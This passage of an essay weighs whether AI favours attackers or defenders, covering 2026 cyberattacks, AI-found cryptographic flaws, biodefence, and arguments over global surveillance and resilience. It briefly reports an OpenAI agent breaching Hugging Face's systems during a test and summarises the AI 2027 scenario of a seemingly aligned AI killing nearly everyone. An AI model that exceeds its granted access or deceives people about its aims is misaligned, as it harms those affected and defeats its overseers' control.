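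### The offence-defence balance over time

Much of the disagreement about AI comes down to the offence-defence balance, which is how the cost of doing harm with a technology compares with the cost of preventing that harm. Time matters as much as cost. If people discover λ serious threats a year, and it takes an average of *W* years to build and deploy a defence against each, then the average number of threats without a defence is

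*L* = λ*W*.

With one new threat every ten years and five years to defend against each, *L* is 0.5. If AI makes discovery ten times faster but doesn't speed up defence, *L* rises to 5. If AI also halves the time needed for defence, *L* is still 2.5. To get back to 0.5, people would have to build and deploy each defence in six months. The robustness view therefore holds only if defence speeds up about as much as discovery does, or if the new threats are milder than the old ones.

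### Cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026

Computer security provides the most evidence so far. In September 2026 Dave Chismon, an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), predicted that AI would help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. A break-in either works or fails, so an automated system can keep trying until one works. Defenders often can't tell as clearly whether they have succeeded. They also work on live systems, so a bad repair can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, as CrowdStrike's update did. Somebody therefore has to consider each change and take responsibility for it, which slows defenders down. When Chismon wrote, software makers had been issuing repairs at record rates for months, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks.

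That changed within two months. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using automated tools that security specialists had built to test their own defences, together with cheap AI models that anyone can download, or with model access that resellers had obtained illegally. The tools are fast, thorough and cheap to run.

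Companies in Japan reported 830 cases of unauthorized access to personal data in the first half of October, compared with 303 in all of September and 1,256 in the previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). That is about 50 a day in October, up from 10 a day in September and three or four a day the year before. Breaches since April had affected a cumulative total of about 260 million people, roughly twice Japan's population, because many people were affected more than once.

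These figures are good evidence of a surge but weaker evidence of its cause. *Double Trouble* (2026), from the website Nippon.com, attributes many of the attacks to AI tools, but the counts in Xinhua's report do not separate AI-assisted attacks from others. The counts also record when companies reported a breach, not when it happened, and one attack on a shared supplier could produce many reports. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* offers the plausible explanation that the language used to make Japanese companies difficult targets for foreign hackers, and AI has removed that obstacle. The language barrier was an unplanned protection, like the slow ships that kept smallpox out of Hawaii.

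When attacks become cheaper, their number can surge without any new technique. Suppose one company in 200 has a weakness an attacker can use, and a successful break-in is worth $10,000. Each attempt earns $50 on average. An attacker who pays a skilled person $500 per attempt will leave these companies alone, but one whose AI tool costs $5 per attempt will try them all.

The same calculation shows why good security practice still works. If companies fix their obvious weaknesses, so that only one in 10,000 can be broken into, an attempt earns $1 on average and even the $5 attack loses money. This fits the NCSC's view that good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools were noisy enough to detect easily, though later ones may be stealthier.

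Both sides can cite this finding. Writers on progress can say that the defence exists and is affordable. Nielsen's side can say that organizations have had the advice for years and many have not followed it, so the problem is a lack of effort and attention, which AI does not automatically supply. The harm was stolen data and interrupted business, far below Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization.

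### Patches and proofs

Defenders have gained from AI too. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The Linux project, whose operating system runs on most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core software in a single month. Even so, Horne warned that Britain might soon see an unprecedented number of incidents, because attackers could also find flaws that organizations had tolerated for too long.

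Fixing software flaws one at a time never shows that none are left. A mathematical proof can show that a program has no flaws of a particular kind, but such proofs used to be extremely laborious. Experts took about 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating system kernel. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written machine-checked proofs for 123 software libraries. A computer can check every step of these proofs, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them.

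This could change the balance a great deal. Attackers will not find a memory error in code proved free of them, however easy searching becomes, as long as the proof covers the way people use the code. But a proof that covers only inputs up to a certain size guarantees nothing about larger ones. Proofs also don't protect against stolen passwords or a key left on a public server, and the autumn's attackers relied on familiar weaknesses of that sort. So the proofs are very good evidence of what defenders may be able to do in a few years, but little evidence of how safe most organizations are now.

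### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography provides evidence for both sides. Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never communicated agree on a secret key, and it protects most web browsing, banking and messaging. It depends on the unproven assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. In September 2026, Pimpale warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI might use new mathematics to break public-key cryptography.

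On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies had told the American government, and they said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not publish their methods or identify the affected systems. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main kinds of public-key cryptography, was affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

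A replacement already exists. Cryptographers expected quantum computers to break the old methods, so they had spent years developing "post-quantum" ones, which use different mathematics. Preparing for one threat turned out to help against another, much as Crawford and Wildavsky would predict. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to the new methods by the middle of 2027, instead of several years later.

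The American cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that attacks make cryptography stronger, because people can trust a method only after experts have tried hard to break it. She wants researchers to disclose dangerous discoveries carefully but not to make fewer of them, since others could make the same discoveries. Most writers on progress would draw the same lesson. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but two companies independently found weaknesses within a few months, which supports her view that others could make the same discoveries.

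The fragility side can point to harm that replacing today's encryption won't undo. The US National Security Agency warned on 2 December that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. Anyone who recorded a message in 2020 can keep it until they have the means to decrypt it, and changing the encryption method in 2027 won't protect it. Replacement will also take years, even with a much earlier government deadline. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that an executive order moved the government's own deadline from 2035 to 2030, and that organizations must decide what to do about equipment they cannot update.

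There is some doubt about the replacement too. On 30 November Anthropic published unrelated results on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The attack is not practical, and Goldwasser thinks it would need an astronomically large quantum computer, but Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in the mathematics over the long run. Deutsch argued that new knowledge makes the balls in Bostrom's urn safer. Here new knowledge made a widely trusted technology more dangerous. The outcome was fairly good mainly because careful people made the discovery first and earlier knowledge had already produced a substitute.

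### Pathogens, vaccines and clean air

Biology offers much less evidence, and a mistake there could be far worse. AI models may one day let someone specify the properties of a virus and receive a design. Virus design still lags behind protein design, and Nielsen finds experts sharply divided about how soon it will work. Some people would misuse such a tool. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes in the 1990s, when such work was much harder than it is now, and injured thousands of people. Sumnima Singh, writing in the magazine AI Frontiers, notes that most studies of AI and biological risk test how much AI helps novices, although trained biologists might do more with it.

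Defenders can use AI too, to spot an unfamiliar virus in wastewater or hospital samples and to design a vaccine within days. But companies designed Covid vaccines that quickly without the AI models of 2026, and most people still waited a year or more for a dose. Trials, manufacturing and delivery took up nearly all of that time. Faster design will therefore help only a little unless those steps also become faster.

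Some protections work before anyone knows which virus is spreading. Hospitals have long used ultraviolet lamps near the ceiling to kill airborne tuberculosis bacteria, and newer lamps use a wavelength that barely penetrates skin, so they could run in occupied rooms. Researchers still know little about how much such lamps would slow an epidemic in ordinary buildings. Carl Shulman has observed that a laboratory built for dangerous pathogens costs roughly $1,000 a square foot, within a small multiple of the price of San Francisco property. Nielsen takes the comparison to suggest that a rich society could afford to make its buildings much safer against infection, as it has already done with fire.

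### Why defence wins in some fields and loses in others

Repairs are much easier to deploy in some fields than in others. Once an engineer has fixed a flaw in a program, copying the fix to a million computers costs almost nothing, so defence does well wherever updates are automatic. Replacing the cryptography in old industrial equipment may mean replacing the equipment. Vaccines are harder still to deploy, because somebody has to make each dose, deliver it and persuade a person to accept it.

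The faster harm spreads, the less time defenders have to respond. Suppose infections with a new virus double every three days. Without countermeasures, one case could double 33 times in 100 days, enough to infect everyone alive, so a vaccine that arrives on day 100 is too late. If cleaner air, masks and testing stretch the doubling time to six days, there are only about 100,000 cases by day 100, and the vaccine can still stop the epidemic. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or change their behaviour, but measures that slow the spread can still matter more than a faster vaccine. Data theft usually doesn't spread beyond its victims, so companies that were not attacked have time to learn from those that were.

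The number of targets and the attacker's goal also matter. A thief moves on when a company is well protected, so each company that improves its security mostly protects itself. Someone who wants to cause a pandemic needs only one poorly protected city, anywhere in the world. But defenders don't have to protect everybody against a contagious disease. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, cutting transmission by more than two-thirds makes the outbreak shrink.

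Defence may therefore win in software within a few years, after a damaging period in which attackers do better. Society can survive such a period in software and learn from it, but it might not survive one in biology, so a forecast that defence will eventually win is much less reassuring there.

The best models may also give defenders a head start if companies let them look for weaknesses before anyone else can. Anthropic and OpenAI did something like this with cryptography. But it works only while a few careful companies stay ahead, and it leaves those companies with secrets that could compromise much of the internet. That is the kind of dangerous power described in the third claim.

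## Central control or many separate defences

Any organization strong enough to keep a dangerous technology out of the wrong hands can do great harm if it makes a mistake or bad leaders take control of it. The robustness and fragility views therefore disagree about remedies as well as risks. Bostrom thinks protecting a vulnerable world in general would require much stronger policing and global governance. His critics reply that a government with those powers would be a single point of failure for civilization. They prefer many separate defences, though these may not be enough against the worst inventions.

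### Four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world

Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting dangerous technologies, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. Restriction mostly buys time, because somebody else will probably make the same discovery later. The other three help against some dangers much more than others:

| Remedy | An easy weapon of mass destruction | A safe first strike | Small harms by billions of people |
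|---|---|---|---|
| Changing motives | Little use, since a few attackers may be enough | Could help a lot, since only a few governments need to change | Little use unless people become far more altruistic |
| Preventive policing | Essential | Little use, and might make war worse | Helps governments enforce rules they have already agreed |
| Global governance | Needed if any country refuses to police its people | Could solve the problem by disarming everyone | Could make every country do its part |

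The possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rival governments got along as well as Finland and Sweden do. But Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people, so better control at home could make wars worse.

Bostrom also considers narrower measures, such as censorship, controls on materials and the threat of prison, but nobody could rely on them against a weapon as simple as the easy bomb.

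### What the surveillance would involve

To prevent attacks with an easy weapon, the police would have to stop almost everyone who began preparing one. Bostrom illustrates this with a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors. At $140 per person a year, watching eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion, or roughly 1 per cent of world output. Bostrom thinks the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

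A central surveillance system would have to be almost perfect. If 8,000 people tried to release a deadly virus and the system stopped 99.9 per cent of them, eight would still succeed. If it also wrongly flagged each person in the world just once in ten years, officers would have to handle more than two million false alarms a day.

Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to build any of this after a black ball appeared. People might be able to use a method for mass destruction within hours or days of its publication, while the surveillance system would take years to build. He also doesn't expect governments to cooperate quickly once the danger is obvious. Both superpowers knew throughout the Cold War that nuclear weapons might destroy them, yet after decades of effort they had achieved only limited disarmament. He therefore suggests that governments could build the system in advance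 and leave most of it unused.

Bostrom accepts much of the case against central control. Surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority persecute everyone else. A world government captured by a harmful ideology, which he calls a "single point of failure", might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way. He admits that a surveillance system kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for whoever came to power next. Designers could reduce this danger by requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the system. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one that frightened governments would start in a crisis.

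### The world state as a catastrophic risk

Maxwell Tabarrok, a writer on progress, argued in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022) that a global surveillance state would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. He set aside the loss of freedom it would cause and judged it only by Bostrom's own standard.

He first notes that states caused the human-made events that came closest to killing 15 per cent of the world's population. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's people. A single world government would prevent wars between states, but many of the worst massacres and famines happened inside one country. Civil wars can be just as deadly. The war in third-century China that killed 19 per cent of humanity, by Cirillo and Taleb's estimate, followed the collapse of an empire.

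A world state would also remove a check that other countries provided in most of these cases. The Khmer Rouge lost power in 1979 because Vietnam invaded, and some Cambodians had already escaped across the border. People living under a murderous world government would have no neighbouring country to rescue or shelter them.

Tabarrok argues that even if the leaders of such a state sincerely wanted to prevent catastrophe, they would have to suppress dissent to stay in power, perhaps from more than 15 per cent of humanity. They would want to slow economic growth, because newly rich groups demand political influence, as merchants and industrialists did in Europe. They would also need the most dangerous weapons to defend their monopoly. Bostrom himself suggests that a global institution might keep some nuclear weapons in case a country tried to rearm. His surveillance system also depends on AI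 that watches everyone and can alert armed police. Tabarrok concludes that the state would search the urn for black balls while preventing everyone else from developing defences.

Governments do have a poor record with dangerous weapons, and some of the evidence comes from Bostrom's own paper. The American government built the atomic bomb after Einstein and Szilard warned it about the weapon. During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three briefcases that controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. But after eight decades only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because of treaties and inspections. Tabarrok accepts that such moderate international agreements have helped.

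He also doubts that a world government would use its power well. Most governments could already tax carbon or stop subsidizing fossil fuels, and they often don't, because the people who benefit from a subsidy care much more about it than the people who pay for it. A world government would have the same problem, with the cost spread over even more people.

### Pairing dangers with antidotes

Tabarrok instead proposes faster and broader progress. He assumes that every dangerous invention has at least one antidote, such as a cheap vaccine for an engineered virus, and that discovering both together is safe. Suppose the virus would be invented in year 10 and the vaccine in year 30. Doubling the speed of all research moves these dates to years 5 and 15, so the dangerous period shrinks from 20 years to 10. Having more researchers work at once also makes the vaccine more likely to arrive before the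 virus or at the same time.

A reader objected in the comments that an invention protects no one until people have made and distributed it. An attacker may need to release a virus only once, while a vaccine has to reach almost everybody. Tabarrok replied that an antidote, by his definition, must be cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger if both were discovered at the same time. For example, a virus that costs $5 per infection might require a vaccine that costs $1 per dose. This definition answers the objection but makes it much harder to believe that every black ball has an antidote.

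Critics also said that Tabarrok had exaggerated Bostrom's position by writing that, for Bostrom, even a small credence in the vulnerable world hypothesis requires controlling and watching everyone on earth. Bostrom says only that the hypothesis gives a reason for surveillance and global governance, that the strength of this reason is proportional to the hypothesis's probability, and that other considerations might outweigh it. Tabarrok admitted that his wording had been "a little sloppy", but pointed to the paper's list of policy implications, where Bostrom writes that a general capacity to deal with black balls that make mass destruction easy "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Bostrom does regard such a system as the only general protection against these weapons, as Tabarrok says, though the critics are right that he does not recommend it all things considered.

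The reader who objected to the argument about antidotes also pointed out that temporary surveillance of a few dangerous activities would not require a permanent world state. This is a good reply to much of the essay, though governments sometimes keep emergency powers after the emergency ends.

The remaining disagreement is about probabilities, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance this century of an invention that only universal surveillance could contain, and that a world state would contain it nine times out of ten. The state removes 1.8 percentage points of risk, so it makes the world safer only if its own chance of causing an equally bad catastrophe is below 1.8 per cent. Tabarrok's history suggests that this chance could easily be higher. But if the chance of such an invention were 30 per cent, the state would make the world safer as long as its own chance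 of causing such a catastrophe was below 27 per cent.

### Deciding which technologies protect people

Differential technological development does not require a world state, because researchers, donors and companies can speed up protective technologies on their own. Tabarrok supports this but objects to governments slowing dangerous technologies. If governments banned laser enrichment of uranium, companies building power stations would obey, while North Korea would probably ignore the ban. An imprecise rule may also delay protective technologies.

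Nielsen (2024) argues in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that it is also hard to tell which technologies are protective. A missile shield may make a country more willing to attack because it no longer fears retaliation. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who has vaccinated only his own side. In 2002 Bostrom named superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as a technology worth promoting because it would help against other dangers, although he recognized that it was dangerous itself. Nielsen suspects that few people would now count work on it as protective. He recommends that people from different backgrounds judge each technology independently and revisit their judgements regularly.

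Nielsen still thinks the idea is useful, partly because societies already do it well in some fields. The first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, had three crashes in its first year. Passengers could see the danger, so other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. He calls this the "safety loop". It works badly when the harm is slow, hard to measure or spread over people who never bought the product. Taxes and public institutions can sometimes make up for this. He thinks partial bans can help too, even if they won't stop the most determined people.

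The safety loop depends on learning from accidents. If a danger leaves no time to adapt, protection must already be in place, so people have to choose it before they know exactly what the danger will be. This favours broad protections such as cleaner indoor air, which would slow the spread of many airborne diseases. Broad protections would not help against a dominant recipe for ruin, which no technology could defend against.

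Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a version of this called defensive acceleration in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. He wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier without putting a central authority in charge, such as air filtration and more secure software. This avoids Tabarrok's problem of a captured world state. But the defences work only if people adopt them, and many organizations have neglected even basic computer security. Air filters would also do little against a superintelligent AI that could change its methods.

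Not everyone who uses the phrase "defensive acceleration" wants to avoid central control. OpenAI used it in May 2026 to describe *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, which gives approved developers and American government partners access to a specialized biology model. The company decides who counts as a defender, which is probably sensible for a model that could also help someone make a weapon, but is very different from Buterin's idea.

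### Toner's adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, objects to central control for a broader reason. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), she borrows a distinction from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies* between dynamism, a world of constant experiment and competition, and stasis, which values stability and control. Toner thinks several popular AI safety proposals lean too far towards stasis, including licences for training advanced models and plans for a single leading AI project. She calls Bostrom's paper probably her least favourite on existential risk. But she also regards an AI takeover as a threat to dynamism, because it could kill people or leave them powerless to experiment.

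Her alternative for dangerous misuse is based on how the cost of AI falls. The best model at any moment is very expensive to train, but matching its abilities soon becomes much cheaper. Rules that cover only the most expensive models will therefore miss a cheap model that can help a novice make smallpox. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium, until ordinary soil contained enough and inspectors had to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land.

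She uses "adaptation buffer" to mean the time between when a leading model first gains a dangerous ability and when that ability becomes widely available. Governments and companies can use this time to secure power grids, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. Testing models early and delaying open releases would lengthen the buffer.

If an ability costs *C* to develop at first and the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, someone with a budget of *B* can afford to develop it after

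log(*C*/*B*) / log *r*

years. With a first cost of $100 million, a budget of $10,000 and a tenfold fall every two years, that is eight years. But the buffer ends as soon as any company releases a comparable model that people can download. By 2026 such models were only months behind the best ones. If a hospital needs three years to replace vulnerable equipment and the buffer lasts six months, it is exposed for two and a half years.

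Toner accepts that very fast progress could overwhelm this strategy. A new technique might also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She does not offer the strategy as protection against AI takeover, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. She also thinks civilization is probably doomed if real black balls exist. But she thinks many dangerous inventions are only dark grey, with risks that depend on how well society prepares, and that treating them all as black would do harm in the many possible worlds with no black balls. That is reasonable for someone who thinks black balls are rare, but she concedes Bostrom's point about the worst case.

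### Avoiding, defending and remedying

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) explain in more detail what adaptation would involve. They assume people have certain AI systems and look for ways to reduce the harm at three later points. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive, defence keeps it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

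If criminals use AI to write convincing emails that trick employees into revealing passwords, a company can avoid some attacks by making its staff's contact details harder to find. It can defend against others by training employees to recognize the emails and requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. If the criminals still get in, a remedy such as planting false documents among the real ones may make what they steal less useful. No single measure has to work every time. If avoidance prevents half of all attempts, and defence independently stops 90 per cent of the rest, only one attempt in 20 succeeds, and remedy then reduces the harm it does.

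This helps much less when a single success would be catastrophic or when people can't repair the damage. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that some harm may be irreversible if it goes unchecked even briefly. They note that people took decades to reduce smoking after learning that it was dangerous. One of their remedies for loss of control is for government agencies to remove harmful AI systems from important jobs, much as competition authorities overrule companies, but this works only while people still have the power to remove those systems.

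### Resilience as the main policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Toner and make resilience their main policy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that governments should plan for AI as they would for other powerful technologies, rather than as an uncontrollable superintelligence. Their position is close to Wildavsky's preference for resilience over anticipation, though they also favour preparing before harm occurs.

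"AI as Normal Technology" argues that limiting powerful AI to a few organizations creates single points of failure, and compares the danger to the computer worms that spread among machines running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If someone steals a restricted model, a society that relied on the restriction would have no other defence ready. Fewer researchers would also be able to study how the best models fail. For biological weapons, the essay favours controls on dangerous materials and equipment, because these work whether or not the attacker used AI.

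Narayanan and Kapoor recognize that their policy has a drawback if they are wrong about superintelligence. Early warning systems, research on AI risks and protection for whistleblowers would help in either case, but open models and competition among many developers might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing openness and competition cautiously and being ready to change course. However, a government cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a change of course might come too late.

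They also reject calculations like the one about a 2 per cent chance, because nobody has similar past events or a precise model from which to estimate the odds of an AI catastrophe. They would choose policies that still work if their main assumptions prove false. This rule is sensible, but it counts against open release of the most capable models as well as against a global surveillance state.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues that restrictions on access can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by at most a few months. To keep those abilities scarce for longer, governments would need to control which models anyone could publish, and one breakthrough in cheap training could still undo the policy. The paper also points out that people adapted to earlier hacking tools that were far better than any human at finding certain flaws, though the adjustment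 was painful and for a time teenagers could shut down major websites. The attacks in the autumn of 2026 fit this pattern so far, but the pattern would be a poor guide to an engineered pandemic, which could kill millions before people adapted.

### What governments and OpenAI have paid for

Separate defences need many people to act, so they are hard to organize. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed American federal policy in May 2026 and called its record on resilience "underwhelming". They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Some members of Congress had written a letter asking for better coordination on cyber risks. The executive order that brought forward the government's deadline for replacing old encryption is a useful adaptation, though its original purpose was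 to prepare for quantum computers.

OpenAI and its foundation have promised much more money under the name of resilience. The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* reported in December 2025 that the OpenAI Foundation had committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience" but had not said how quickly it would spend the money. In 2026, *Resilience in the age of AI*, by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, named four areas for the resilience programme: biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation was then finalizing more than $130 million in grants, about 0.5 per cent of the $25 billion, and promised to name the recipients soon. On 1 October 2026 its website still linked to Zaremba's essay as the latest news of the programme.

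Zaremba, like Crawford, uses Underwriters Laboratories as an example of how people made electricity safe. He also recognizes the main difference: people had decades to do that and may have only years for AI. The plan to concentrate on biological defences that work against many pathogens is a good response to the shorter time, because people can build them before they know which one is coming.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* announced grants to 14 independent projects on economic opportunity and resilience. The next month, its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to help essential services protect themselves against cyberattacks. American operators will benefit first, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). OpenAI announced the funding less than two months after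 one of its agents, during a test, breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The $1 billion covers training, technical support, partnerships and subsidized access to OpenAI's own security models, so operators cannot spend all of it as they choose. Many could not otherwise afford such tools, and the autumn's attacks showed how badly some organizations need help. But if thousands of water companies and power stations use the same models to find their weaknesses, they may all miss the same ones.

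## Where progress writers stand on AI risk

Crawford and OpenAI's Zaremba both offer Underwriters Laboratories as a model for making AI safe. Writers on progress disagree about whether such a laboratory could handle the danger from AI. Some expect AI to become safer much as electricity and flying did, while others fear that it could end the long run of improvement. Nobody seems to have surveyed the movement on this, so the evidence comes from its prominent writers. They range from Tyler Cowen, who thinks humanity should press ahead, to Michael Nielsen, who gave up working on AI.

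### Cowen on prediction

In March 2023 Cowen published an essay on existential risk and AI, which The Free Press later reprinted. He wrote that almost everyone alive has lived in a bubble "outside of history", in which American dominance of much of the world kept Americans fairly safe and no truly radical new technology arrived. He expected AI to be such a technology, so he is confident despite believing that AI is powerful.

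Tyler Cowen's case for going ahead with AI rests on doubt about forecasts. In a passage reproduced on Glasp, a site where readers save quotations, he wrote that nobody at the beginning of the printing press had any real idea what it would change, and that the same was true of fossil fuels. He added that destroying is easier than creating, so people who discuss an open future at length will talk themselves into pessimism. For example, it is much easier to describe how a city might burn down than to predict how London would grow. Cowen treated an AI catastrophe as one remote possibility among many and concluded that "we should take the plunge".

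Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, quoted that line in his post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody knows what will happen, things will be fine. Alexander put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 33 per cent, and granted that in most futures humanity would survive and Cowen could tease him for having worried. But he argued that ignorance about the future is as good a reason for caution as for boldness. He added that although nobody could foresee what the printing press would do, nobody had a serious reason to think it might kill everyone.

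A November column in Advisor Perspectives (2023), published days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, makes the same comparison with printing and electricity. The columnist admits that people who weigh the risk of extinction against the gains from AI, as a Stanford economist (very probably Charles Jones) had done, "still end up pretty scared". With γ at 2, Jones's planner would accept a risk of at most 29 per cent in return for 10 per cent growth and half the death rate, and so would turn down AI at Alexander's 33 per cent. Cowen therefore has to reject estimates like Alexander's, since the benefits of AI may not outweigh a risk that high.

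According to EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Cowen thought that people worried about AI risk needed a more convincing case and were too willing to give up freedom and strengthen the state over an uncertain risk. By September 2026 he was challenging them to make predictions that people could invest in, the columnist Matthew Yglesias reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026). Yglesias answered that he had mostly received optimistic investment advice from people worried about AI safety, such as to buy shares in the chip maker Nvidia, and that it had paid off.

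Yglesias has a good answer. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that AI doubles share prices and a 30 per cent chance that it kills everyone. Money is useless to her in the second case, so she buys the same shares as someone who is certain of the boom. We can therefore use share prices to test whether AI will be powerful, but hardly to test whether it will be fatal. Investors could still profit from predicting smaller disasters. Anyone who expects AI-assisted attacks to get much worse could bet against companies that insure the victims, and Cowen could fairly ask why more people worried about AI don't.

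Tyler Cowen remains impressed by AI. In February 2026, after OpenAI linked a model to an automated laboratory and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 per cent, he said the result would "go down as some kind of turning point". But according to The Book Haven, he told the magazine The Point that he had never been convinced that AI would rise up and destroy the world.

### Deutsch on artificial people

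David Deutsch is also calm about AI. He relies less on forecasts than on a distinction between programs that do what their makers designed them to do and a program that could create new explanations, as people can. "Creative Blocks", his 2012 essay for Aeon, argued that a program of the second kind would be a person. Exceptionally creative people have always been able to do enormous harm by turning to evil, and societies have always needed good ideas to defeat bad ones. Deutsch expects that contest to continue whether minds run on brains or computers. He thinks enslaving artificial people would be a disastrous way to try to win it.

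Much alignment work looks wrong from this point of view. If an artificial mind is a person, its makers should raise and persuade it, and have no right to make it obey. People who fear AI and people who want to sell obedient assistants would both dislike this conclusion.

The weak part of Deutsch's argument is the comparison with a gifted human. Parents take about twenty years to raise a child, who has one life and one body. A company could copy an artificial person a million times in an afternoon, and if the original had a bad idea, every copy would start with it. Deutsch's theory of progress depends on people criticizing one another's mistakes, which works much less well when the critics all make the same ones. He might answer that artificial people would soon diverge, as human twins do, and that humans could use the same hardware to improve their own thinking. Both replies assume that humans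 will have time to argue with artificial people before artificial people have the power to ignore them.

### Pinker's quarrel with Alexander

Steven Pinker has been more sceptical about AI risk. In early 2023 he complained that people who feared extinction had lost touch with biology, psychology and the history of technology, and piled one doubtful assumption on another. Cowen quoted him in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) and added that Pinker was harsh, "but my view is not far from his".

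In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he thinks formal debates reward clever retorts more than truth. He suggested that bets should be about verifiable predictions. He accepted that AI has real dangers but stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". His first example was the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses human bodies as raw material.

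His main argument is that an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. He also thinks that such a system, however clever, has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. He thinks his opponents instead treat intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals to dull people, to clever people, and finally to an all-knowing machine.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that he needs no theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass human beings. He also reviewed Pinker's earlier forecasts. In a 2022 argument with Alexander, Pinker guessed that larger models would still make simple mistakes, such as miscounting the trophies on a table after someone adds one to two,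 but GPT-4 answered the trophy question correctly. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially. By the time of Alexander's letter, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander accepts that improvement will level off eventually, but sees no reason to expect this to happen just below the human level.

Alexander is clearly right about the forecasts, but Pinker's point about experiments still holds, because mathematics doesn't need them. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who worry a lot about AI, also expect research to speed up least where experiments are slow. If an AI had to learn by trial and error how to overpower humanity, its first attempts would probably fail, and people would have a warning. Pinker's point is less reassuring about computer attacks, because an attacker can practise on a private copy of the target's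 software as often as it likes.

In his essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (23 November 2026), Pinker separates concern for AI safety from belief in AI doom. He begins with *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast that Alexander helped to write. In one of its endings, an AI that seems aligned cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker notes that 2027, which the forecasters had called the most likely year, was six weeks away, but he also mentions that their median dates were later.

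Alexander and Pinker may be closer on policy than in tone. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), a satire written in Rand's voice, the essayist Hollis Robbins observes that both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. She also quotes Pinker calling Alexander's percentages "moods with decimal points".

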